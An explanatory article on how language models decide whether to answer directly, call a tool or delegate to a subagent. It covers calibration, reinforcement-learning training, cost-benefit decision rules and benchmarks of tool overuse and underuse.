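# How language models decide when to use a tool or delegate, and what they must know about their own reliability

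## Tools, subagents and the choice to answer directly

On its own, a large language model can only write text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most models now in use are connected to other software, such as a calculator, a code interpreter, a search engine or another language model, and can request help from it partway through an answer. The model usually decides for each question whether to make a request or answer directly. Researchers are increasingly studying what that choice depends on, how often it is wrong and how training changes it.

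Suppose a model has a calculator and a user asks for 235 × 48, which is 11,280. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts this product among those a model can work out directly. A hard task in the paper's benchmark, When2Tool, is to multiply 39,006,255,142 by 342,002,902,703 and then subtract 702,386,298, which gives 13,340,252,482,137,117,062,528. The calculator handles both problems equally well, so the choice to use it depends on the model's unaided accuracy, which is the probability that this model gets this question right with no tool. Researchers estimate that probability by sampling many answers.

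The same problem arises outside arithmetic. A model may or may not have stored a particular fact, such as the capital of France or the year of the Treaty of Tordesillas. It also may or may not be able to follow a procedure without error, whether that procedure is one line of code or a program that loops twenty times. In each case the model has to act on an estimate of its own reliability, even if it never states that estimate.

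### How a call works, and how a subagent differs

A tool call is a structured request that outside software can run. The developer first puts a list of the available tools into the model's context, meaning the text the model reads before it writes. For the large product, the rest goes like this:

1. The model writes a call in a fixed format, with the name of the calculator function and the expression to evaluate.
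2. The software around the model recognises the call, halts the model's writing and runs the calculator.
3. The software inserts the result into the context as text.
4. The model resumes writing with the result in view, and produces either the answer or another call.

The model does not run the calculator itself. It decides to make the call before it sees any output, so it can base that decision only on its own estimates. The result comes back as text, which the model may copy wrongly or disregard.

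Calling a subagent uses the same loop as calling a tool. The model in charge of the task, called the orchestrator, writes a request. Software then starts a separate model instance with that request as its instructions, and adds the instance's report to the orchestrator's context. The distinction between tools and subagents was never sharp. Two of the five tools in *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a question-answering system and a translator, were themselves language models.

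A calculator returns the right number if it receives the right expression, but a subagent can misread its instructions or return a wrong answer in a confident tone. If the subagent is a copy of the orchestrator, it is likely to fail on many of the same questions. When deciding whether to delegate, an orchestrator therefore has to judge the subagent's reliability as well as its own. The subagent may also make calls of its own, which makes the time and compute it will use hard to predict.

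### Need depends on the model

Sun and colleagues ran six open-weight models on their benchmark without tools. On average, the models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones, but results varied widely between models. Qwen3-1.7B solved 37.0% of the easy tasks, while Qwen3-32B solved 82.8% of them and 69.1% of the medium ones. The larger model was therefore more likely to solve a medium task than the smaller one was to solve an easy task. Size predicts success only roughly, though. Llama-3.3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, solved 74.7% of the easy tasks, about the same as a Qwen model with 4 billion.

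Whether a question needs a tool therefore usually depends on the model, and any list of such questions has to specify which model it is for. Qwen3-1.7B may need a calculator for a problem that Qwen3-32B can solve without one. The exceptions are some of the benchmark's hard tasks, which are about invented events and fictional games that no model can have learned.

How researchers measure a model's need for a tool also matters. Sun and colleagues labelled each task by whether the model succeeded without the tool. This is simple, but if a model gets a question right half the time, the label depends on luck. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, instead drew 30 answers to each question and took the fraction that were correct. This distinguishes questions the model always gets right or wrong from those it sometimes gets right, where deciding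 whether to call a tool is hardest.

What a model can do unaided, what it estimates it can do (its self-estimate), and how readily it calls for help are easy to confuse. Toolformer shows that the third can change while the other two stay the same. Under ordinary text generation, the model called a tool on 8.5% of the questions in WebQuestions, a factual question set. Schick and colleagues then changed the generation rule so that a call would start whenever the call marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, not only when it was the most likely. The model then called a tool on 100% of the questions, although its knowledge had not changed. The call rate is therefore not a reliable measure of a model's self-estimate.

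### Calibration and discrimination

A model's estimates of its own reliability can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match its actual success rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well its estimates rank the questions it will get right above those it will get wrong.

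| | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate in each group, so a perfect score is 0. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better, and the score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

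Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which questions to send to a tool. Model B is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 91% and a success rate of 60%, yet a rule of "call below 90%" would send exactly the four questions it gets wrong. Both models fail if their confidence is taken at face value and the cut-off is set at 70%, because A calls the tool every time, six of them needlessly, and B never calls it. A has the better Brier score, even though B's confidence is more useful for choosing which questions to send.

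Poor calibration is often the easier fault to fix, because someone else can rescale the model's confidence scores. Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on human feedback looked very miscalibrated, but that one fixed adjustment to their output probabilities largely corrected this on three tests. Rescaling would not help Model A, because it gives every question the same score.

Real results show the same split. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict its own success on trivia, then tested the predictor on arithmetic. It ranked the problems very well (AUROC 0.928), but its probabilities were much less accurate than those of a version whose training included arithmetic (Brier score 0.194, against 0.042).

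None of these measures isolates self-knowledge. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models monitor themselves, points out that ECE and the Brier score reflect both how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how confident the model is overall. AUROC depends partly on how good the model is at the task, so comparisons between a strong model and a weak one need particular care.

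### Training on checkable answers

Models learn much of this behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. One complete attempt, including any tool calls, is a rollout. For mathematics and code, a simple program can score a rollout by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes rewards of this sort, plus a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. An outcome-only reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct.

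The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of rollouts, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1. Each rollout's score, known as its advantage, is its reward measured against the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far one batch can change the model. If only one rollout in 16 is right, it scores about +3.87. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

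Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a proposal to drop the division for this reason, though the model then learns less from rare successes on hard questions. Other variants discard questions with no successful rollout. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the variants still rely mainly on the reward for the final outcome.

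With outcome supervision, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If two rollouts both answer 235 × 48 correctly and only one of them used the calculator, they receive the same score, so the score doesn't indicate whether the call was necessary.

GRPO is also on-policy, or very nearly, because its rollouts come from the current model (in practice, a very recent copy) rather than a fixed set generated earlier. *DeepSeekMath* compared these two sources of data using a simpler method, fine-tuning only on correct samples. Sampling from the current model made little difference early in training but a clear one later, once the model had drifted away from the one that generated the fixed data.

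A collection of examples marked "needs a calculator" goes out of date in the same way. It records the knowledge boundary of the model it was built around, which is the line between what that model can and cannot answer unaided. Training can move that line a long way. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination during its training. An estimate of its own ability that was accurate at the start would have been far too low by the end.

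### From self-prediction to tool overuse

Research on models' self-estimates began separately from research on tool use. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested two forms of self-assessment. For P(True), they showed a model one of its own answers and measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true. For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained the model to predict, before answering, how often it would be right. The largest model's predictions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on a story-completion task outside its training.

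They also raised a lasting objection to this work, that the predictor might only be learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, they took two models of equal size that had learned from different text and looked at trivia questions only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other did. The second model showed a similar gap, 0.477 against 0.409. Each model's predictions therefore reflected some knowledge specific to that model, but the difference was only about six percentage points. Another result is relevant to tool use. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when its context included an encyclopedia article on Idaho's hall of fame.

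In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick and colleagues had a model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran them, and kept a call only if its result made the following words easier for that same model to predict, by at least a set margin. A lookup that told the model nothing new would therefore tend to be dropped. The measure was noisy, though, and one search that returned facts about an unrelated pop single still made the following words easier to predict. *Toolformer* describes the model, after fine-tuning on the remaining calls and under ordinary generation, as "calibrated to some extent" about when to call. The test measured discrimination, meaning whether the model chose to answer alone where it was more likely to be right. On a set of factual statements to complete, it was right on 44.3% of those it chose to handle alone, against 34.9% of all of them with the tools switched off. On WebQuestions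 the difference was one percentage point. The method ignored the resources a call uses, and *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) named the resulting habit tool overuse, which is calling a tool when the model could have answered correctly without it. The opposite error, tool underuse, is answering directly when the unaided answer is unreliable and the tool would have helped.

The models have changed a good deal since then. Toolformer made at most one call per input and could not feed one tool's output into another, whereas an agent today may face dozens of decisions about tool use in a session. Kadavath and colleagues worked mostly with models that had only learned to predict text, and warned that further training might distort calibration in ways a simple adjustment could not fix. Such training is now routine and extends to tool use. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for instance,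 applies group scoring to mathematical reasoning with tool calls inside the rollouts. A July 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether models recognise the limits of what they know, no established account of how this later training affects that ability, and little work on tool use.

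## The decision rule and the value of knowing one's own reliability

Let p be a model's unaided accuracy on a question, and q the probability that it gives the right answer if it calls the tool. Let V be how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and c the extra cost of the call in money, time and computation, in the same units as V. Counting a wrong answer as zero, a direct answer is worth pV on average and a call is worth qV − c. Calling is therefore better when

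(q − p) × V > c

A model should call a tool when the gain in its probability of answering correctly, multiplied by the value V of a correct answer, exceeds the extra cost c of the call. If the model is right with probability p unaided and q with the tool, it should call when p is below q − c/V. For example, if q is 0.98, a correct answer is worth 1 and a call costs 0.05, the model should call the tool when its unaided accuracy is below 0.93.

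Suppose a model is 0.98 accurate with a tool and each call carries a penalty of 0.05, so calling scores 0.93 on average. If the model's unaided accuracy is 0.90 but it estimates 0.97, it expects the tool to add only 0.01. That is less than the penalty, so it answers directly and scores 0.90 on average, losing 0.03 through tool underuse. If its unaided accuracy is 0.96 but it estimates 0.85, it expects a gain of 0.13 and calls the tool. It then scores 0.93 when a direct answer would have scored 0.96, losing 0.03 through tool overuse.

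An error in the self-estimate matters only if it leads to the wrong choice, and the loss then depends on how far the true accuracy is from the threshold. A model that is right half the time but estimates its accuracy at 0.90 is off by 0.40 and loses nothing, because it should call the tool at either accuracy. A model with an accuracy of 0.92 and a self-estimate of 0.94 answers directly when it should call the tool, but loses only 0.01.

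### The model needs two estimates

The rule depends on the difference between the model's reliability alone and its reliability with the tool. The second is easy to confuse with the reliability of the tool itself. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several models a calculator that makes no arithmetic errors and tested them on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the models, called the calculator on 97% of the problems and scored 0.02. When the researchers let it call the calculator on only 20% of the problems, its score rose to 0.14. The model often failed to use the calculator properly, so its reliability with the tool, q, was very low.

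Low unaided accuracy does not by itself justify a tool call, because the tool may not improve it. Suppose a model can make only one call and has two questions. On the first, its accuracy is 0.5 with or without the tool. On the second, the tool would raise its accuracy from 0.7 to 0.95. A model that calls the tool wherever its confidence is lowest would use the call on the first question and gain nothing, when using it on the second would have gained 0.25. The same problem arises when a small model passes some of its questions to a larger one. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives the best rule for passing questions on and uses it to examine when the small model's confidence is an adequate substitute for that rule.

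A model's need for help is easier to estimate than the benefit of using a tool. Wu and colleagues point out that need depends only on the model and the question, whereas benefit also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. They trained small classifiers on the models' internal activity to predict need and benefit. The classifiers usually predicted need more accurately than the models' own statements did, but they did not predict benefit reliably.

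No tool can raise accuracy above 1, so if the model answers correctly with probability p on its own, a tool can improve its accuracy by at most 1 − p. If a right answer is worth V and a call costs c, the model should answer directly whenever (1 − p)V is less than c, whatever the tool is. For example, if V is 1 and c is 0.05, it should answer directly whenever its own accuracy is above 95%. Justifying a call requires knowledge of the tool as well as of p.

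### What self-knowledge is worth

Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard. It always answers the easy ones correctly, but it answers the hard ones correctly only 20% of the time. With a tool, it is right 90% of the time on both kinds. A correct answer scores 1 point, and each tool call subtracts 0.1. The model averages 0.6 points per question if it never calls the tool and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it always does. If it could tell easy questions from hard ones, it would answer the easy ones directly, averaging 1.0, and call the tool on the hard ones, averaging 0.8. Its overall average would be 0.9, which is 0.1 better than always calling.

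| Accuracy with the tool | Cost of a call | Never call | Always call | Choose perfectly | Advantage over always calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Half of the advantage in the first row comes from the penalty for calling the tool and half from the tool's errors. If calls carry no penalty and the tool is perfect, the model may as well call every time. Knowing its own reliability helps the model only if calls carry a penalty or the tool errs on questions the model would have been more likely to get right on its own.

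Raising the cost of a call makes self-knowledge more valuable only up to the point where always calling and never calling do equally well. This happens at a cost of 0.3, where both policies earn 0.6 and perfect choice earns 0.8, a maximum advantage of 0.2. Above a cost of 0.7, a call isn't worth making even on the hard questions, so self-knowledge is again worth nothing.

The self-estimate is useful only if it is fairly accurate. Suppose the model in the first row mistakes each kind of question for the other a quarter of the time. Each missed call loses 0.6 and each needless one loses 0.2, so the model scores 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.65 on the hard ones. Its average is 0.80, the same as if it called every time. With a worse self-estimate than this, the model would do better to always call.

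Real tools do make some answers worse. Wu and colleagues asked seven models to describe 500 entities drawn from real chat logs, with and without web search, and scored the answers for factual accuracy. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44% of the answers that had been poor or middling without it but worsened 32% of those that had been good. The researchers also calculated what each model would have scored by searching only where search helped. Depending on the model, this was 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the score from always searching, even without counting the cost of the searches. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it always searched, and would have scored 0.94 by searching only where it helped.

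Those gains are an upper limit, because they come from choosing after both results were known. Some of the gain is luck that no model could have predicted. If a model has a 50% chance of being right with or without the tool, and the two outcomes are independent, choosing the better one afterwards gives 75% accuracy, but knowing its own reliability in advance could not raise its accuracy above 50%.

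Harmful calls are also common in work with images. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers questions about pictures using tools for tasks such as reading text and detecting objects. They recorded 15,782 calls and asked for the model's best answer just before and just after each one. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time, and otherwise made no immediate difference. The average gain in accuracy was therefore under two percentage points per call, before accounting for the resources used. This measure misses calls that help only later, but most of the calls seem to have been unnecessary. A simple classifier that read the transcript and blocked unpromising calls cut token use to 64–69% of the original and left average accuracy about the same.

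### Older versions of the rule

The theory behind this rule is much older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should use the "reject option" and decline to classify something. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer only when p is above 1 − c. This is the call threshold for a tool that is always right, with V equal to 1. If the tool is right only with probability q, calling it has an expected penalty of c + (1 − q), and the threshold falls to q − c.

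Chow's rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a system with a penalty of 0.2 for declining. The system only needs to determine whether p is above 0.8, so it would act the same way at 0.88 and 0.96. This is why the overconfident Model B in the earlier comparison could still choose well with a cut-off of 90%.

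A single cut-off can fail, however, when probability estimates are less accurate for some kinds of cases than for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections if the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Similarly, a language model that is overconfident about dates but not about sums could call a tool more readily for questions about dates.

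Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information addresses how much a decision-maker should pay to find something out. In one of his examples, a company bidding for a contract could learn the lowest rival bid in advance. The information is worth the company's expected profit if it chooses its bid after learning this, minus its expected profit if it chooses without knowing. If the company would make the same bid whatever it learned, the information is worth nothing. By the same reasoning, a web search is worthless if no result would change the model's answer, however unsure the model is. Liu and colleagues' ToolGate paper cites Howard and defines the value of a call as q − p, where q is the probability of a correct final answer with the call and p is the probability without it.

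Howard's calculation also applies to self-knowledge. The advantage of 0.10 in the first row of the table is the most the model should give up to learn which kind of question it faces. The calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker, which can disregard a misleading report if it knows how reliable the source is, so free information never lowers its expected payoff. The calls that replaced right answers with wrong ones show that a language model may fail to disregard such reports, and a call can then have negative value even when it is free.

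Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejection. Learning to defer, which Mozannar and Sontag developed in 2020 for a classifier that can pass cases to a human expert, accounts for the expert also making mistakes, more often on some cases than others. The system learns when to pass a case on while it is learning to classify, so it can concentrate on the cases it will keep. The decision about what to hand over therefore affects what the model becomes good at, unlike in the simpler problem, where the model is already trained and p is given for each question.

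### Choosing again at every step

A model can start reasoning and call for help later if the attempt is going badly. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to this situation. At each token, the method estimates the probability that the current attempt will end in a correct answer, given what the model has written so far. If the estimate falls below the value of a fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model, the attempt stops and the fallback takes over. If the fallback is a tool call worth qV − c, the condition for stopping is the threshold from the start of this section, with p updated as the model works.

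With perfect estimates, this policy never does worse on average than letting every attempt finish, and it does better whenever it might stop one. It also does at least as well as applying the threshold only once, to the question alone. In the experiments, a small classifier made the estimates from the model's internal activity, and the researchers measured accuracy on the attempts allowed to finish. The model Phi-3 solved 16% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems. When the policy stopped 90% of the attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods tested. For Qwen2.5, which solved 43% of the problems, the figures were 91% and 75%.

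Waiting for this extra evidence uses computation, so when each method stopped 10% of the attempts, the step-by-step policy saved only 63–86% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone. The experiments withheld doubtful answers instead of passing them to a tool. They therefore show how well the model's chance of success can be judged partway through an attempt, but do not measure how much a particular fallback would help.

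The policy can also stop too early. Suppose the fallback is worth 0.5 and an attempt has a 45% chance of success. The next step will show either that the approach works, which raises the chance to 90%, or that it has failed. The policy stops at once and earns 0.5. A model that took one more step would continue half the time, for 0.9, and use the fallback the other half, for 0.5, which averages 0.7. Davidov and colleagues call this the "option value of waiting" and show that it is the only way deciding later, at a fixed point, can beat their policy. It matters most in problems where a single check settles whether an approach is sound.

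A task can continue after a tool call, unlike after an abandoned attempt. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) addresses a similar problem in simulated driving, where control can pass back and forth between a machine and a human. Its system compares the total expected cost of giving control to each, including the cost of the switch and of what is likely to follow. Similarly, a search that leaves p unchanged may still be worth making because it turns up a document that the model can open with its next call, but a model that looks only one step ahead would skip the search.

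*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents, which have to weigh the resources that further exploration would use against the expected value of what they would learn. The method gives the agent explicit estimates of the relevant probabilities to use in its reasoning before each choice, and it depends on those estimates being accurate.

More reasoning cannot always replace a call. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) uses the example of an agent that sees a Rubik's Cube one face at a time. If the right move depends on stickers on a hidden face, the agent cannot work it out by thinking harder about the visible one. In terms of the threshold, more reasoning no longer raises p, and only an action that reveals new information can change it.

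### Should agents call only when they have to?

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a stricter standard than weighing benefits against drawbacks. They say an agent should call an external tool only when this is "epistemically necessary", meaning that the agent cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already knows and has in its context. In one of their examples, two agents correctly answer whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers, one from memory and the other by looking up both names. Wang and colleagues count the lookups as a fault.

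Their rule is to reason internally when the estimated chance of unaided success is at least α, and to call a tool otherwise. The value of α can vary with the agent's tolerance for risk and its working conditions. If q, V and c are the same for every question, this rule matches the cost-benefit rule when α is set to q − c/V. If they vary, the two rules can disagree. Because Llama-3.2-3B had low unaided accuracy on GSM-Hard, the α rule would have sent most of the problems to a calculator that the model could not use properly. The rule can also call a tool too rarely. With α at 0.95, a model that is 97% accurate would answer directly even if it had a free, perfect tool, and would get three questions in every hundred wrong that the tool would have got right.

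Wang and colleagues do not base their rule on cost. One of their arguments is that every task requires a minimum of "epistemic effort", which an agent can divide between reasoning and tools. This is true by definition, because they define the minimum as the least total effort of any successful approach. It does not follow that reasoning is the better way to supply that effort. A calculator is surely better for multiplying two twelve-digit numbers.

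Their more substantial argument concerns learning. If a model in training can get the right answer from a tool, it earns the reward without practicing how to solve the problem itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that its own ability on such problems will stagnate, even if it could have improved. This is plausible, but they don't test it experimentally. It also applies only while the model is learning. A deployed model with fixed parameters does not get better at recalling opera composers by answering from memory, so using a tool doesn't deprive it of any improvement.

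Even in training, losing practice at a skill matters only if the skill is worth having. Research on learning to defer counts it as an advantage that a system can leave some cases to the expert and concentrate on the rest. Wang and colleagues argue that a model with more ability of its own will be more robust where tools are unavailable or unreliable. That is a good reason to penalize calls during training, and the cost-benefit rule can include the penalty in c, but it does not justify refusing a useful call that uses few resources once training is over.

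The position has some empirical support. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that access to tools made most models less accurate on problems they could usually solve without them. But the cost-benefit rule also excludes calls that make the answer worse, so this finding does not favour either rule. The rules differ on calls that are useful but not strictly necessary.

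Such calls are easiest to justify when the stakes are high. Suppose a model is 97% accurate about a drug dose and would be 99% accurate after looking it up. If a right answer is worth 1 and the lookup carries a penalty of 0.05, the lookup isn't worth making, because its expected gain is 0.02. If avoiding a mistake is worth 100, the expected gain is 2, forty times the penalty. Wang and colleagues can allow for this by raising α, which they let depend on tolerance for risk. But then whether the model counts as reliable, and therefore whether the call counts as necessary, depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and the result is close to the ordinary cost-benefit calculation.

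A model can be confident in a fact that is out of date. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) lists frozen knowledge among the basic limitations of language models. If an office has changed hands since a model's training data was collected, the model may name the previous holder every time, with high confidence. Looking up the current holder is necessary by Wang and colleagues' definition, because the model cannot answer correctly from memory, but its self-estimate does not reflect this, and sampling more answers would only produce the same name. To decide well, the model has to recognise that this kind of fact changes.

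Some users also want a source they can check, so a search can be worthwhile even when q equals p. If a citation adds value s, the condition for calling becomes (q − p)V + s > c. An accurate self-estimate is not enough to decide such cases, because the benefit of the call does not come from a more accurate answer.

Similar reasoning applies to actions. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes an agent that, before refunding a charge, needs evidence that this charge is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund and that the amount is right. If the agent has looked up only a different charge with the same details, the refund may go through and even be correct, but nothing the agent looked up supports it. Wang and colleagues could answer that the evidence is part of the task, so the lookup is necessary. Their rule would then cover this case, but the agent would have to know what the task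 requires as well as how likely it is to be right.

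## How often models call too much, call too little or withhold answers

To count how often a model calls a tool unnecessarily or fails to call one it needs, researchers first have to decide which questions require a tool. They use several criteria, and the choice can determine whether a model appears to call too often or too rarely.

### Labels that are the same for every model

The simplest approach is to label each question as needing a tool or not, and to use the same label for every model. *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model recognises that a request needs a tool and whether it picks the right one. The recognition test has 1,040 queries, according to *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025). A fixed label works for a question about tomorrow's weather, which no model can answer from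 memory. It works less well for a sum or a historical fact, because whether a tool is needed depends on the model.

Other benchmarks avoid this difficulty by testing something else. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test of whether models write correct calls. Its irrelevance test offers only tools that don't fit the request, and a model passes if it makes no call, whether it answers correctly from memory or says it can't help. The fourth version has 240 of these items and another 884 in its "live" portion, according to EvalScope's *bfcl v4* documentation.

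In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) examine what a model does instead of calling a tool. For each request, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to four prewritten responses: a tool call, a question asking for missing information, an admission that it can't answer, and a direct answer. They used a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to keep only requests that need live data, a database or something similar, so they count any direct answer as made up.

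The two benchmarks can rank the same model very differently. In Ross and colleagues' comparison, xLAM 7B, a model built for tool calling, had the highest score on BFCL's irrelevance test (79.8%) and the lowest on When2Call (42.7%). Some models preferred a tool call even when the prompt listed no tools. Llama 3.1 70B did so on 57% of these questions and Qwen 2.5 72B on 23%. Size made little difference among the Qwen models, as those with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters all scored between 48.9% and 50.9% overall.

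A model that is better at noticing a missing tool is not necessarily better at completing the task without it. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) removed a required tool from each task and asked models whether they had the right tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "no" or "I don't know" 70% of the time and GPT-4o 6%, but GPT-4o completed slightly more of the tasks (28% versus 25%).

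These benchmarks test whether a model understands its tools and the request, but they provide little evidence of whether it knows its own reliability. When2Call in particular cannot detect unnecessary calls to a suitable tool, because none of its questions can be answered from memory.

### Labels that depend on the model

A label that depends on the model needs a cut-off for unaided accuracy, and three recent papers set very different cut-offs. Zeng and colleagues sample eight unaided answers and call a question simple if at least half are right. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, sample ten and say the model needs a tool unless all ten are right. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, sample eight and count the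 question as known if even one is right. In When2Tool, Sun and colleagues instead use fixed difficulty levels, which they checked by running models without tools.

The table gives the probability that a question counts as needing a tool under each of the three cut-offs.

| Unaided accuracy | Fewer than half of eight answers right | At least one of ten answers wrong | None of eight answers right |
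|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Under Cheng and colleagues' criterion, a question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time has a 65% chance of being classed as needing a tool. Under Chen and colleagues' criterion, a question that the model answers correctly only 20% of the time has an 83% chance of being classed as known.

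Each criterion acts as a threshold on unaided accuracy, though chance affects which label a question gets. The two labels are equally likely at an accuracy of about 0.44 under the first criterion, 0.93 under the second and 0.08 under the third. Under the decision rule, a threshold of 0.93 suits a reliable tool that costs little to use, while 0.08 would suit only a very poor or very expensive tool. Chen and colleagues use their label to select training examples, where one correct unaided attempt is enough to give the model something to imitate. As a measure of need, the label would mark many questions that the model usually gets wrong as not requiring a call.

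The number of samples also affects how many questions count as needing a tool. When Cheng and colleagues raised it from 5 to 10 to 15, the share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% to 32.0% to 34.7%, averaged over four models. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the share rose from 22.5% to 28.2% to 31.4%. With enough attempts, any question that the model can get wrong will count as needing a tool. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are, had a smaller effect.

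None of the three criteria takes account of whether the tool would help.

### The first overuse rates

An early sign of the problem came from Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *SMARTCAL*, who found that models misused a tool in over 20% of their reasoning steps on a set of factual questions. In 2025, Qian and colleagues defined an overuse rate in SMART:

overuse rate = α × β

Here α is the share of all questions that the model can answer correctly without tools, and β is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the rate was 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.3% for Mistral-7B. On harder problems adapted from the MATH benchmark, the rates were 35.6% and 12.5%.

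The overuse rate depends on both a model's ability and its readiness to call a tool. Mistral's rate is much lower than Llama's because Mistral could answer fewer of the MATH problems without a tool (17.25%, compared with 53% for Llama). Dividing each overuse rate by the model's unaided accuracy shows that Mistral called a tool on about 72% of the problems it could answer alone, and Llama on about 67%.

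Qian and colleagues also gave two agent systems built on GPT models 50 GSM8K problems that need no tools, and told the systems to use tools only when necessary. XAgent used its file system 35 times, partly to save unneeded results, and ran Python code 7 times. AgentGPT called its code-writing tool 16 times, in one case after it had already produced the answer. The agents took about ten times as long as the GPT models alone.

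To reduce overuse, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned models on more than 3,000 questions that mix steps a model usually handles well with steps that need a tool. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which ones needed a tool and justified each choice. On GSM8K, the training cut Mistral's tool calls from 3.56 to 0.45 per question and raised its accuracy from 55% to 59%. Llama's overuse rate on the same benchmark fell from 66.2% to 37.8%.

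On the MATH problems, Llama's calls fell by more than half, from 1.93 to 0.88 per question, but its overuse rate barely changed, at 35.2%. It seems to have learned to make fewer calls on each problem without learning which problems needed none. The training labels may be part of the reason. GPT-4o generated the labels for which steps are difficult, and every model was trained on the same division between easy and difficult steps, regardless of its own abilities.

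The same experiments showed some underuse of tools. When users' requests lacked two to four important details, GPT-4o asked an average of only 1.17 questions, even though it had a tool for asking the user.

### Calls on easy and hard problems

Zeng and colleagues published a much broader comparison in April 2026. They gave 16 models the 1,319 GSM8K test problems without tools and sorted the problems into easy and hard for each model based on its score. They then repeated the test with a Python interpreter that the models could choose whether to use.

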